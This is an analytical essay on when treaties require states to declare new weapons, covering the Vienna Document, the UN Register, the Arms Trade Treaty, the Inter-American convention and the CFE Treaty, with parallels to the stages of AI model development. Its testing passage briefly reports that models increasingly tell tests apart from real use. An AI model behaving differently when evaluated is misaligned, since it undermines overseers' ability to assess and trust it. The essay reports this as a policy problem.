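# When States Must Report New Weapons and AI Systems: During Development or at Entry into Service

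## Weapon programmes, AI models and the moments at which they can be reported

Military transparency agreements differ on when a state must tell other states about a new weapon. Under most agreements on conventional arms, such as tanks, aircraft and warships, a state reports only once it has deployed the weapon, added it to its inventory or sold it abroad. Some nuclear and biological agreements cover earlier stages, including flight tests, the decision to build a facility, and research. These stages can be decades apart, because a fighter aircraft may take more than twenty years to get from first studies to squadron service. Governments now face the same question about AI models, which can move from one stage to the next in weeks.

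A transparency regime is an agreement under which states regularly give each other information about their armed forces or weapons. A declaration is a state's formal report of an item or activity, and the trigger is the event that makes that item or activity reportable.

### What a transparency regime is for

A transparency regime differs from a limit on arms in what counts as a breach. A state that buys 500 new tanks breaks a treaty that caps its purchases at 400, but it complies with a transparency regime if it includes all 500 in its next declaration. The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly created in 1991, is one of the purest examples of a transparency regime. As Tulliu and Schmalberger explain in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a lexicon from the UN's disarmament research institute, governments volunteer yearly figures on their imports and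 exports in seven classes of heavy weapon. The Register doesn't limit how many they may buy. Some agreements combine reporting with limits. Under the Vienna Document, officials from across Europe, North America and Central Asia exchange figures on troops and major weapons each December, according to the OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency*. The document also restricts how many very large exercises a state may hold.

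The usual argument for such regimes starts from misjudgement. Tanks can be used for defence or attack, so a state tends to take growth in a rival's forces as evidence of aggressive intent. It arms in reply, and the rival draws the same conclusion. Tulliu and Schmalberger argue that as war looks more likely, each side has more reason to strike first, especially if it holds a lead that it expects to lose. Accurate figures don't end the rivalry, but they remove the part that rests on guesswork. *Military confidence building measures*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), likewise says that information exchange helps to prevent misperception, miscalculation and escalation. This is plausible but hard to test, since a war that was prevented leaves little evidence. Declarations can also do harm. In the preface to the lexicon, James Leonard, a retired ambassador, warns that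 a poorly negotiated agreement can end in recriminations over compliance and erode the confidence it was meant to build.

A declaration can also buy time. Warning time is the interval between a declaration and the date on which the declared system can be used:

warning time = date of first possible use − date of declaration

If a state declares a missile in 2030 and its first unit is ready to fire it in 2034, other states have four years' warning. If it declares the missile on the day that unit is ready, they have no warning, and if it declares a year later, they have already been exposed for a year. Whether four years is enough depends on how long other states need to respond. If they need six years to counter the missile, they will still be exposed for two.

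Declarations also make checking possible, because inspectors at an air base can compare the number of aircraft they count with the number the owner declared. The UN Register allows a cruder check, since one state's reported exports should match another's reported imports. More thorough inspections still take place. Romano's *Spangdahlem Air Base bolsters transparency with arms control verification visit* (2025) reports that 54 inspectors from 28 nations visited that US base in Germany on 15 May 2025 under the Vienna Document. Russia had abandoned the document in March 2022, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025).

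All such checking depends on which event triggers the duty to report. If the rules do not cover prototypes (examples built for testing before series production), an inspector who sees an undeclared prototype in a hangar has no grounds for complaint.

### The stages of a weapon programme: the F-35

In principle, a weapon goes through research, development, prototype, testing, production, delivery, deployment and perhaps export, but real programmes are less orderly. The F-35, a US stealth fighter, is a good example because its history is public. Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2022), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

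*Research.* The programme began in late 1993 under another name, after a defence review ended two other aircraft projects. It had no agreed design at this stage, and three industrial teams later proposed airframes.

On 16 November 1996 the Pentagon chose Boeing and Lockheed Martin to build and fly two demonstration aircraft each. Boeing lost the competition, and its design never became a weapon. A rule requiring states to report prototypes would still have covered both companies' designs.

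*Development.* The programme entered what the Pentagon formally calls system development only after Lockheed Martin won in October 2001. The first F-35A, the air force version, flew on 15 December 2006. The Marine Corps version, which can land vertically, first flew in June 2008, and the aircraft-carrier version in June 2010.

*Testing and production.* Testing and production overlapped. The Pentagon started buying production aircraft in fiscal year 2007, the year of the first flight. Formal operational testing began on 3 December 2018, when the aircraft still had 873 unresolved deficiencies. Approval for full-rate production came on 12 March 2024, by which time Lockheed Martin had built more than 990 aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024). If a rule uses the word "production" without defining it, the start of production could be either fiscal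 year 2007 or 2024, about seventeen years apart.

*Entry into service* is the point at which armed forces take a weapon into operational use. US forces mark it by declaring "initial operational capability". For the F-35, the Marine Corps did so on 31 July 2015, the Air Force on 2 August 2016 and the Navy on 28 February 2019. The Congressional Research Service cautions that the services define the term differently. The Air Force wanted a first squadron of 12 to 24 aircraft, the Marines 10 to 16 and the Navy 10, and each service planned to start with a different software package. All three missed their original target dates by more than three years.

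*Delivery and export.* Nineteen governments have agreed to buy the F-35. Norway was an early customer, and NATO's Secretary General welcomed its aircraft at Ørland air station on 10 November 2017 (NATO, 2017). Russia requested an inspection on 27 November. Three Russian officers toured the base under escort on 5 December, according to newsinenglish.no's *Russians guided around F35 base* (2017), and a Norwegian officer confirmed that nobody had shown Russia the F-35 before. Norway controlled all photography and limited the visit to declassified information.

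If the F-35A's first possible use is dated to August 2016, when the US Air Force announced that it was ready for combat, a declaration at the award of the prototype contracts would have given other states almost twenty years' warning. A declaration at the development contract would have given them nearly fifteen years, and one at the first flight about nine and a half. The Russian officers at Ørland saw the aircraft sixteen months after the Air Force's announcement.

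Russia knew of the F-35 long before December 2017, because Congress had been debating its budget in public for two decades. For a programme this open, a declaration adds official confirmation and a chance to see the weapon, but little warning. The figures better indicate how much warning a rule would give of a programme of similar length that a government had kept secret.

The F-35 has also kept changing since it entered service. The Block 4 modernisation package includes new sensors, electronic warfare systems, weapons and dozens of software upgrades, and the Congressional Research Service reports that many of the package's capabilities will not arrive until the 2030s. An aircraft that a state declared in the 2010s could therefore be a rather different weapon twenty years later under the same name. Transparency regimes try to deal with this through the idea of a new type, which is a weapon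 model different enough from those already declared to need its own declaration.

### The stages of an AI model

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on how developers manage risk, groups safeguards into three stages: training, deployment and monitoring after deployment. A reporting rule needs to distinguish more stages than these.

A *training run* is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, computers feed the model text, compare its predictions with what comes next, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across trillions of words.

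The standard measure of a run's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. For language models a common rule of thumb is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one, and where only the parameters that the model uses for each token count. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Confusingly, engineers also use FLOP *per second* to describe the speed of a chip. Ten thousand chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish this run in about 52 days. The developer picks the number of parameters and the amount of text in advance, so it knows the approximate total before the run starts. Few things about a fighter programme are as predictable.

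*Further training.* The first training run produces a model that continues text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, work through problems and use software tools. This also counts as a training run under the definition above if it changes the model substantially. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One of these techniques lets the model use more computing power on each answer. This requires no training, so a model can become more capable without any training run for a state to declare.

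*Testing.* Developers measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities, but the results can be inconclusive. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that reliable testing before deployment has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A declaration of test results is therefore probably weaker evidence about an AI model than about a weapon such as an aircraft, which does not fly differently when it is being tested.

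*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, before or without public release. The AI company Anthropic put a first early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model, which is dated 7 April, six weeks later. The *System Card* also discloses that by then staff were using the model "quite broadly", often with less human interaction than earlier models had received. For an AI model, entry into service means the start of real use inside or outside the developer, though whether internal use should count is disputed.

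A developer can release an AI model by selling access to everyone, restricting access to chosen customers, or publishing the parameters for anyone to download. Only publishing the parameters is irreversible. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work.

*Incorporation in a military system.* Armed forces may build a model into a drone, a targeting system or planning software. This can happen long after the model's release, or before it if the forces get their own version. Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that states draw on existing European transparency measures for such uses. A declaration at this stage would describe the military system, though the model inside it might be one that millions of civilians already use.

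This sequence differs from the F-35's in two main ways. First, an AI model has almost no production stage. Once the parameters exist, a developer can copy them in hours, and the practical limit is the number of chips available to run the copies. Counts of items, which conventional declarations mainly rely on, would therefore reveal little. Second, the Pentagon ran the F-35 programme and knew its state at every step, whereas a government whose leading AI models come from private companies may not know that a training run has begun, and so could not declare it.

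### The possible triggers

The table shows the two sequences side by side. Its entries are based on the assumption that other states rely only on the declaration, without information from spies, satellites or newspapers. The order of the rows is approximate. Norway, for example, received F-35s more than six years before full-rate production began.

| Trigger for a weapon | Nearest equivalent for an AI model | What other states learn | What they can still do about it |
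|---|---|---|---|
| Start of research | Decision to prepare a training run | An aim and perhaps a budget; almost nothing about performance | Propose a ban or limit before anything exists; start research of their own |
| Development contract | Start of the training run | The builder, the intended design and a planned date; for AI, the planned FLOP and the location | Negotiate a limit; begin work on a counter; ask for a halt |
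| First test of a prototype | Testing of the trained model | That it works, and roughly how well | Prepare defences; bargain over numbers or conditions of use |
| Production or delivery | None | How many, and how fast | Adjust their own purchases and training |
| Deployment | Internal deployment | That someone can use it now, and where | Change military plans; ask to see it; check it against the declaration |
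| Export | Release, or transfer to another state | Who else has it | Protest; reassess the recipient; compare the two sides' reports |
| Upgrade in service | Further training, or incorporation in a military system | That a familiar system can do something new | Revise earlier assessments; ask for a fresh declaration |

Early declarations leave other states more options but give them less reliable information. In 1997 the Pentagon planned to buy 2,852 of the future F-35s for US forces. It now plans to buy 2,456, not counting aircraft for flight tests. A state that had sized its air defences to the earlier figure would have prepared for about 400 aircraft too many. If it had also relied on the original target dates, its defences would have been ready more than three years before it needed them.

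## Reporting at deployment: how the Vienna Document works

The Vienna Document is one of the most detailed agreements under which states report a new weapon only when they deploy it. All 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) have accepted it. It is politically but not legally binding, so a state that ignores it faces complaints but no court or penalty. It was first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. Paragraph numbers below refer to the 2011 version, cited here in the OSCE's Russian edition, *Венский документ 2011 года о мерах укрепления доверия и безопасности* (2011). The English edition uses the same numbering.

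### What states file, and when

By 15 December each year, every state sends all the others a description of its forces as they will stand on 1 January (paragraph 10). The description names each army unit down to the brigade or regiment and locates its headquarters to the nearest ten seconds of latitude and longitude, about 300 metres or less. It also gives the number of major weapons of each type in the unit. A new type of tank will therefore appear in the description once a brigade has it, but the entry will give only the tank's name and how many the brigade has.

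Under paragraph 11.2, a state must supply technical data on a new type or version of weapon when it first submits plans to deploy it, or at the latest when it first deploys it in the zone of application (the territory the rules cover). If another state has already supplied data on the same model, a later user can confirm that those data fit its own weapons and add its own name for the model. States also tell each other when they retire a type (11.3).

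Annex III of the document fixes what the data must include. For every battle tank, a state gives:

- the type
- the national name
- the calibre of the main gun
- the unladen weight

For a new type or version of tank, it adds:

- whether the tank has night vision
- whether it has additional armour
- the width of its tracks in centimetres
- whether it can float
- whether it has snorkelling equipment for crossing rivers underwater

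The state also supplies photographs of the tank from one side, from above and from the front, with a note of the models and versions they represent.

This is mostly a recognition guide. An inspector at a tank park can use it to identify the equipment there and compare that equipment with the tables. It gives little idea of how well a tank fights, because it has no fields for armour thickness, the gun's range and accuracy, or the software that aims the gun. An upgrade that changed only the software could leave every entry the same.

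Deployment plans come under paragraphs 13 and 14, are due on the same date, 15 December, and cover the following year. A state gives the type and name of each weapon it will deploy, the total number and, where possible, the number going to each unit. It also says how far the new weapons will add to existing ones or replace them. If a state intends to give one brigade 40 new tanks in 2031, the other states should learn the tank's name and the number in December 2030. They should also learn whether 40 older tanks will leave service, which helps neighbours work out whether the force is growing.

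Finally, the first state to deploy a new type in the zone must show it to representatives of all the other states "at the earliest opportunity" and no later than one year after deployment starts (31). The OSCE's *Decision No. 11/10 Vienna Document Plus* (2010) also allows a state, in exceptional cases, to hold the demonstration before formal deployment if it has an example of the weapon to show.

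This looks like a small step towards earlier reporting. *Vienna Document 2011*, an OSCE article about the revision, says that states wanted to combine demonstrations with other visits to save money. The decision permits an early demonstration but does not require one. It also limits the demonstration to "any phase of the deployment process", so it does not cover a prototype that the army has not yet decided to buy.

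### How much warning a deployment plan gives

A plan filed on 15 December 2030 covers deployments from 1 January to 31 December 2031. It gives 17 days' warning of a weapon that reaches its first unit on 1 January and 381 days' warning, or about twelve and a half months, of one that arrives on 31 December. If deployments were spread evenly over the year, the average warning would be (17 + 381) / 2 = 199 days, or about six and a half months.

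The table treats the day of first deployment as the day of first possible use.

| Case | Date of declaration | First deployment | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned for the start of the year | 15 December 2030 | 1 January 2031 | 17 days |
| Planned for the middle of the year | 15 December 2030 | 1 July 2031 | 198 days |
| Planned for the end of the year | 15 December 2030 | 31 December 2031 | 381 days |
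| Decided after the plan was filed | 1 October 2031 | 1 October 2031 | None |
| Demonstration at the last permitted moment | 1 October 2032 | 1 October 2031 | Minus one year |

The "none" in the fourth row comes from a gap in the rules. Suppose a government decides in February 2031 to deploy a new rocket launcher in October. It has already filed its plan for the year, and paragraphs 13 and 14 do not require it to correct that plan. Under paragraph 11.2, it can wait to report the launcher until it arrives. A government that wanted to surprise its neighbours could take the formal decision on 16 December and still comply with the letter of the rules.

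The Vienna Document's rules on troop numbers are stricter. States must report in the annual exchange any plan to reinforce a unit above a certain size for more than 21 days. If the plan changes or comes too late for the exchange, they must report it at least 42 days before the reinforcement begins (10.3.3). The only exception is for reinforcements that the troops don't know about in advance, which a state reports when they start. A similar clause for new weapons would have raised the minimum warning from zero to 42 days. Any rule with a yearly deadline should probably include one.

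The actual warning time can be somewhat longer than the table suggests, because a unit usually needs months of training before it can fight with a new weapon. Even so, a year gives a neighbour enough time to ask questions, move units or change its training, but not to develop a countermeasure such as a new anti-tank missile.

Norway's F-35s show how the zone affects the amount of warning a report gives. If Norway followed the rules, it listed them in the plan due on 15 December 2016, almost eleven months before the ceremony at Ørland. But by that December the US Marine Corps had counted its own F-35s as operational for more than sixteen months in the United States, where the duty to report deployments does not apply. Russia would have learned from Norway's filing when the aircraft was coming to Norway, but far too late for the filing to serve as a warning that the aircraft was ready for war.

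### What the rules leave out

The zone covers Europe, the adjoining sea area and airspace, and the Central Asian states. It leaves out the United States, Canada and the part of Russia east of the Urals. The OSCE's *Letter from the Chairperson of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2013) records that when Mongolia joined the OSCE, the other states agreed to keep its territory outside the zone. A state with territory both inside and outside the zone can build, test and deploy a weapon outside it for years without declaring the weapon under paragraph 11.2.

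Even inside the zone, states have to report a new weapon only once it is deployed with the armed forces. A manufacturer can test a prototype on a range in Germany or western Russia for a decade without the government having to report it.

The rules also apply only to listed categories of weapon. These are:

- battle tanks
- armoured combat vehicles, and vehicles that look like them
- anti-tank missile launchers built into armoured vehicles
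- guns, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm calibre or more
- bridge-laying tanks
- combat aircraft
- helicopters

A state can introduce a new submarine class, a new air-defence missile or an 82 mm mortar without reporting it. Naval aircraft count only if their unit is permanently based on land. The list doesn't mention drones, and states could argue over whether a large armed drone is a combat aircraft. Small drones, which armies now use in enormous numbers, are clearly not covered. Glod (2025), in *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox*, a review for the European Leadership Network, notes a recognised need to update the Vienna Document for new technologies.

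Other states regard some of these gaps as more than oversights. States have argued for years about including naval forces, which had already been proposed by 2011. The Russian think tank PIR Center (2022) also proposed adding naval forces, along with forces that rotate through foreign bases. Each addition would expose some states more than others, which makes agreement harder than the technical drafting would suggest.

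The technical data requirement in paragraph 11.2 applies to new types and versions, whereas the demonstration requirement in paragraph 31 mentions only new types. A state that fits an old tank with a new gun and calls the result a new version must give the other states a data sheet and photographs, but need not hold a demonstration. Paragraph 11.2 contains no test for telling a version from a type, so the state has some room to choose the label.

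Only the first state to deploy a type has to demonstrate it. If Poland and Spain both buy the same new howitzer and Poland deploys it first, Spain does not have to hold a demonstration. This saves money and makes sense if the two howitzers are identical. It works less well if Spain's howitzer uses different ammunition or electronics, because the visitors will have seen only the Polish version.

### Research as a budget line

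States report research only in the exchange on defence planning (15), and only as spending. Each state describes its defence policy, force plans and budget within three months of the budget's approval. It breaks down its spending on a standard United Nations form, which has research and development as one of its main headings.

Suppose a state's figure under that heading rises from €2 billion to €2.6 billion. Its neighbours learn that it is spending 30% more, but not whether the extra €600 million went on a missile, a tank engine or a laboratory roof. A large new programme may not change the total if the government has cancelled an old one. Governments guard the details for military and commercial reasons, and the budget table doesn't require them to name projects.

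The planning exchange's general descriptions of major equipment purchases and military construction are more useful than the research figure. They include programmes that will start "in the coming years" (15.2.5, in translation). States also report how they have carried out intentions they announced earlier (15.2.6). An open government could use the exchange to give several years' notice of a new aircraft, and Glod credits it with adding "an element of foresight". A secretive government can meet the same requirement with a paragraph about modernising its air force, so the amount of warning depends largely on how open the government is.

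Under a footnote, the planning exchange is not limited to the zone, so it covers American research spending in California and Russian spending in Siberia as well as budgets in Europe. It has the widest geographical reach of the document's provisions but gives the vaguest information on new weapons. States must report much more precise data on a particular tank or aircraft, but only when the weapon is about to enter the zone or has already arrived.

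### What states have actually done

Belarus provides a rare public example of a demonstration. From 4 to 6 July 2018 it hosted 38 representatives from 19 countries and the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, according to BelTA's *OSCE briefed on Belarusian army’s latest weapons* (2018). The guests included officials from the United States, Russia and Ukraine. The programme began with a briefing on the Polonez rocket launcher and the Nona-M1, a 120 mm mortar. The hosts planned to show both weapons on 5 July at a mechanised brigade's base.

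BelTA also reported that the army had received the Polonez in 2016. Even if the first launcher arrived on the last day of that year, foreign officers did not see it until eighteen months later, which looks like a breach of the twelve-month limit. Belarus could reply that receiving a launcher differs from deploying it, and paragraph 31 does not define when deployment starts. A drafter could avoid that argument by tying the deadline to an event with a recorded date, such as the transfer of the first example to a named unit.

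The late demonstration doesn't show that Belarus hid the Polonez, because it may have listed the launcher in a deployment plan months before the army received it. States generally do not publish their filings, so outsiders can't check this and have to judge the reporting system mainly by how many states file.

Those counts were high before the war in Ukraine. By 15 November 2013, 55 of the 57 states had supplied that year's information on their forces, according to the OSCE chairperson's letter. Only 47 had supplied information on defence planning and 49 on their budgets. Four states had sent nothing on either planning or budgets for five years. Participation was weakest in the only exchange that covers research.

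Several participating states, including Iceland and Liechtenstein, have no armed forces and can meet their reporting duty by saying so. Some of the 55 submissions must therefore have listed no weapons. The count also doesn't show whether a state listed every new weapon or got the details right.

Visits provide a partial check on that. In an evaluation visit, foreign officers go to a unit and compare it with its declared data. In an inspection, they look for military activity across a wider area. States carried out 38 evaluation visits and 84 inspections from January to mid-November 2013, slightly more than in the same period of 2012. Officers on such visits have a fair chance of noticing an undeclared tank in a declared brigade, but are unlikely to find one kept at a factory.

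Glod counts 52 of the 57 states as sharing their information on forces on time for 2023. Some others filed late, and Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan usually do not file at all. The earlier figure was 55, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the earlier one includes everything that arrived by mid-November. Russia's absence since 2022 is a much larger change than the small drop in the total suggests. The count gives Russia the same weight as Monaco, although Russia's forces are among those that other states most want to know about.

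### Failed reform and Russia's withdrawal

In 2011 the states agreed to reissue the document at least every five years, but they have not done so since. By 2013 they were discussing 22 proposals, including some on information about naval forces, military transport aircraft and forces deployed abroad. Another proposal dealt with the timing of weapon demonstrations, which national verification officials had also discussed as one of the practical shortcomings in December 2012. None of the listed topics concerned weapons still in development, and the states pressing for change were mostly trying to improve reporting on existing forces.

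In 2019 Germany and 33 co-sponsors submitted a larger package of changes. The co-sponsors were the other NATO members at the time, plus Sweden, Finland, Georgia and Ukraine. Russia rejected the package outright, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. Because the OSCE decides by consensus, Russia's objection was enough to block it. The 2011 categories and deadlines therefore remain in force, even though drones have since changed how armies fight.

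Russia suspended implementation of the document in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and abandoned it in March. Between those dates it still used the document's language. On 26 January, 29 days before the invasion began, Russia briefed the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, the body that oversees the document, on its coming exercise with Belarus. It said that the numbers of troops and major weapons were below the level at which states must give notice, as British diplomats recalled in the UK government's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations*.

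That episode concerned troops rather than new weapons, but it is relevant to any reporting rule with a threshold. A state can reassure others that it is below the threshold just when they are least able to check, as Russia did after suspending the visits that might have tested its figures. Glod concludes that the document "cannot prevent a determined state from invading", and that its value lies in preventing conflicts that nobody intends. This seems right, and it also limits what earlier reporting of weapons could achieve. A deployment plan helps a neighbour that might otherwise misread a routine purchase, but it is of little use against a government that has decided to deceive.

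Most other states still implement the document among themselves, though Armenia and Azerbaijan do so only partly. Russia and Belarus no longer exchange inspections with EU and NATO states, because EU and NATO policy rules out military inspections in the two countries, according to Graef (2025). The remaining exchanges are therefore largely between states that have less reason to fear each other. They keep the procedures in use and inspectors trained, which would make a revival easier, but they provide little evidence of whether the rules can work between adversaries.

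The Forum still meets. The OSCE's *Journal of the 1130th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2026) records that Russia and Belarus both took part on 11 March 2026 and used the meeting to present their own accounts of the war and of military activity in Europe. Their attendance has not led to renewed reporting. On 6 December 2026 Yulia Zhdanova, who heads Russia's delegation to the Vienna arms control talks, questioned whether the OSCE should have any role in a future arms control system, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its report is a reasonable guide to the official position. The next deployment plans are due on 15 December 2026, and unless Moscow changes course, they will not cover the weapons Russia intends to deploy in 2027.

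## Reporting at export or entry into the inventory

Four other agreements tie reporting to different events than the Vienna Document does. The UN Register and the Arms Trade Treaty cover weapons transferred between states. The Inter-American convention on weapons acquisitions and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) also cover weapons that armed forces obtain from domestic manufacturers. None of the four requires a state to report a weapon before it is usable.

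### The UN Register: when a transfer has happened

Governments must report their imports and exports for each calendar year by 31 May of the following year, according to UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026). Under rules that a panel of government experts drew up in 1992, a transfer involves a change of legal ownership and control, and normally the movement of the weapon across a border. A transfer can also take place on the seller's territory if the buyer takes ownership and control there. Norway, for instance, took over its first F-35s in the United States in 2015, two years before the ceremony at Ørland, and trained pilots on them in Arizona.

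The panel left each government to decide, by its own criteria, when a transfer takes effect. Ownership may pass at the factory gate, at the port or after acceptance trials in the buyer's country. Suppose a seller counts 30 tanks when it ships them in December 2031, while the buyer counts them when it accepts them in February 2032. The two states will report the same tanks in different years, so their reports will not match even though both states reported honestly.

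Differences also arise from how states keep records. A group of government experts that reviewed the Register for the United Nations (2016) found that some states report export licences instead of actual transfers. This is because only customs, the armed forces or the manufacturer may know which of the approved exports have left the country. The experts accepted licence data where a state had no better data.

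A weapon transferred on 1 January 2031 need not be reported until 31 May 2032, 516 days later, while one transferred on 31 December 2031 must be reported within 152 days. If transfers were spread evenly over the year, the average delay would be about eleven months. The real delay is often longer because many governments file late. In 2015, only 21 of the 54 states that reported met the deadline.

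The Register also has no rule on new types. States report the number of items in a broad category, such as combat aircraft, and can add the model in a remarks column. A report of twelve combat aircraft may therefore not show that they are of an entirely new design.

A state that doesn't intend to import or export any major weapons can file a "rolling nil" report, which lasts for three years. This small part of the system gives neighbours a statement of the state's future trade intentions as well as a record of the past.

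Reports on weapons from a state's own factories have a weaker status. The General Assembly requests data on imports and exports, but for many years it only invited states to add their domestic procurement as background information. The 2016 experts examined a proposal to give the two equal status. The Assembly's resolution of December 2025 does this only in part. It calls on states "in a position to do so to voluntarily provide" the information, and offers a standard form. A UNODA note for the previous year's reports still had the older invitation. A state breaks no rule under either wording if it leaves out its domestic purchases.

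### The Arms Trade Treaty: licences or deliveries

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, obliges its parties to control arms exports and report on them. It had 118 parties in August 2026 (Solmirano, 2026, *Status of Participation*). Their annual reports are due by 31 May, the same deadline as for the Register. Under Article 13(3), the reports cover "authorized or actual exports and imports" (quoted in Stimson Center, 2025), so each state can choose to report either the licences it granted or the weapons that were transferred.

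Whether a government reports export licences or deliveries can shift the reporting date by years. Suppose it licenses the export of 90 armoured vehicles in 2031, and the manufacturer ships 30 a year from 2032 to 2034. If the government reports licences, all 90 appear by 31 May 2032. If it reports deliveries, the first 30 appear by 31 May 2033 and the last 30 by 31 May 2035.

Licence data are more useful as a warning but less reliable as a count. If the customer cancels the final batch, the report still shows 90 vehicles although only 60 arrived. The figures also won't match the importer's if the importer reports deliveries. A licence report comes out before the first delivery only if the gap between licence and delivery exceeds the reporting delay of five to seventeen months. That is plausible for a new warship or fighter, but less so for vehicles already in stock.

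The option probably made the treaty easier to join, because governments already keep different kinds of records. Holtom notes in *The OSCE and the Arms Trade Treaty* that even the treaty's record-keeping rule accepts either authorisations or deliveries. A drafter who wanted both early warning and accurate totals would have to ask for authorisations and deliveries, linked by a common reference number.

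Parties can leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. They can also restrict a report to other parties, and had done so with 31% of submitted reports, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), a draft for the treaty's annual conference. Many states use the same report for the UN Register. The ATT Secretariat found that 41 of 70 annual reports for 2025 had gone on to UNODA. This saves work, but it can also put licence figures into a database meant for actual transfers.

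### The Inter-American convention: 90 days after entry into the inventory

The *Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions* (1999) requires states to notify the Organization of American States (OAS) within 90 days of a weapon entering their armed forces' inventory, whether the weapon was imported or made domestically. The OAS secretariat promptly passes each notification to the other parties. States also file an annual report on imports and exports by 15 June.

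The convention defines incorporation into the inventory as entry into service, "even for a limited period of time". Issuing twenty new rocket launchers to a regiment for a six-month trial would therefore seem to require a notification. But the convention doesn't require one for prototypes and test items that stay out of the inventory, so a government could argue that the regiment was only testing the launchers. The convention doesn't specify who decides, although parties may consult each other about the information they receive.

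For domestic production, a state can also comply by notifying the OAS that it has committed money for weapons due to enter its inventory in the coming budget year. This gives up to about a year's warning, much like a Vienna Document deployment plan. But the notice replaces the later notification, so if production falls behind, the other parties may wrongly believe that the weapons have arrived. A second, short notice on delivery would have prevented this with little extra work.

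The early notice is optional because the negotiators disagreed. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States wanted a provision for advance notification and Latin American countries objected. Twelve states, including Brazil, Canada and Chile, had ratified the convention when the OAS was preparing for a first conference of the parties in 2009. The United States, the region's largest arms producer, had not, and its absence affects the convention's coverage more than the length of the deadline does.

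### The CFE Treaty: adding a new type to the list

The CFE Treaty, which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in November 1990, limited the heavy weapons each alliance could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each could have up to 20,000 tanks, for example. The parties needed to agree which vehicles counted as tanks, so they attached lists of existing types to the treaty, along with technical data and photographs.

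An article-by-article analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists sets out the procedure for a new weapon:

1. When a new type, model or version enters service with a state's armed forces in the zone of application, the state notifies all the other parties.
2. It sends the technical data and photographs at the same time.
3. Within 60 days, the parties start to update the lists in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing committee.

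An update did not count as an amendment, so no parliament had to ratify it. The Inter-American convention's weapon categories are much harder to change because that takes a formal amendment. They were identical to the Register's when states adopted the convention, according to a United Nations report of 2000. In 2003 the Register's experts recommended lowering the artillery threshold from 100 mm to 75 mm, and the General Assembly agreed, but the convention's text still has 100 mm.

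The CFE's definition of "in service" is unusual because it depends mainly on where a weapon is and what it is for. Under the text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), a tank in the zone is in service unless an exception applies, such as those for tanks still in manufacture, used only for research or awaiting export. A tank counts even if its crew cannot fight with it. This avoids the kind of dispute over readiness that the F-35's three different service dates would cause.

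A state might try to delay reporting by leaving finished tanks at the factory. The treaty allows its exceptions only where they fit a state's normal practice. A state that notifies an unusually high number of exempt weapons in more than two successive yearly exchanges must explain why if another party asks. Such a clause is useful for any rule that exempts unfinished items, though a surplus could build up for several years before the state has to explain it.

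Listing could be contentious because a listed weapon used up part of a state's allowance. During the negotiations the Soviet Union insisted that the treaty exclude the MT-LB, an armoured vehicle that it used mostly to tow guns. Under the compromise, an MT-LB no longer counted towards the limits once the Soviet Union had removed its infantry seats and welded ammunition racks inside. At signature the Soviet Union reported that it had not converted 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs, and only those counted. States have less reason for such disputes under a regime that sets no limits.

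The treaty no longer operates between Russia and NATO members. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023. NATO members that were parties responded to the withdrawal by suspending the treaty. Its procedure for new types remains a good model for drafters, but a new Russian or American tank in Europe no longer triggers a notification.

### One vehicle under all four agreements

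Canada joined all four agreements, so a hypothetical Canadian armoured vehicle can show how they differ. Suppose the Canadian army puts the first vehicles into service in Canada on 1 March 2031 and sends some to Germany on 1 September 2032. Canada licenses an export to Chile on 10 March 2033. The exported vehicles arrive and change ownership on 1 October 2034, and the Chilean army adds them to its inventory on 1 December.

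The table assumes that the CFE Treaty is operating again, that states report on the last permitted day, and that they name the model even where this is optional. Delays are counted from 1 March 2031.

| What triggers the report | Date | Delay | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's funding notice (Inter-American convention, optional) | 31 March 2030 | 11 months *before* service | Parties to the convention |
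| Entry into Canada's inventory (Inter-American convention) | 30 May 2031 | 3 months | Parties to the convention |
| Canada's domestic procurement (UN Register, voluntary) | 31 May 2032 | 15 months | Everyone |
| Arrival in Germany (CFE) | 1 September 2032 | 18 months | CFE parties, with photographs |
| Export licence (Arms Trade Treaty, if Canada reports licences) | 31 May 2034 | 39 months | Treaty parties, and the public unless Canada restricts the report |
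| Entry into Chile's inventory (Inter-American convention) | 1 March 2035 | 48 months | Parties to the convention |
| Delivery to Chile (UN Register, and Arms Trade Treaty if states report deliveries) | 31 May 2035 | 51 months | Everyone, through the Register |

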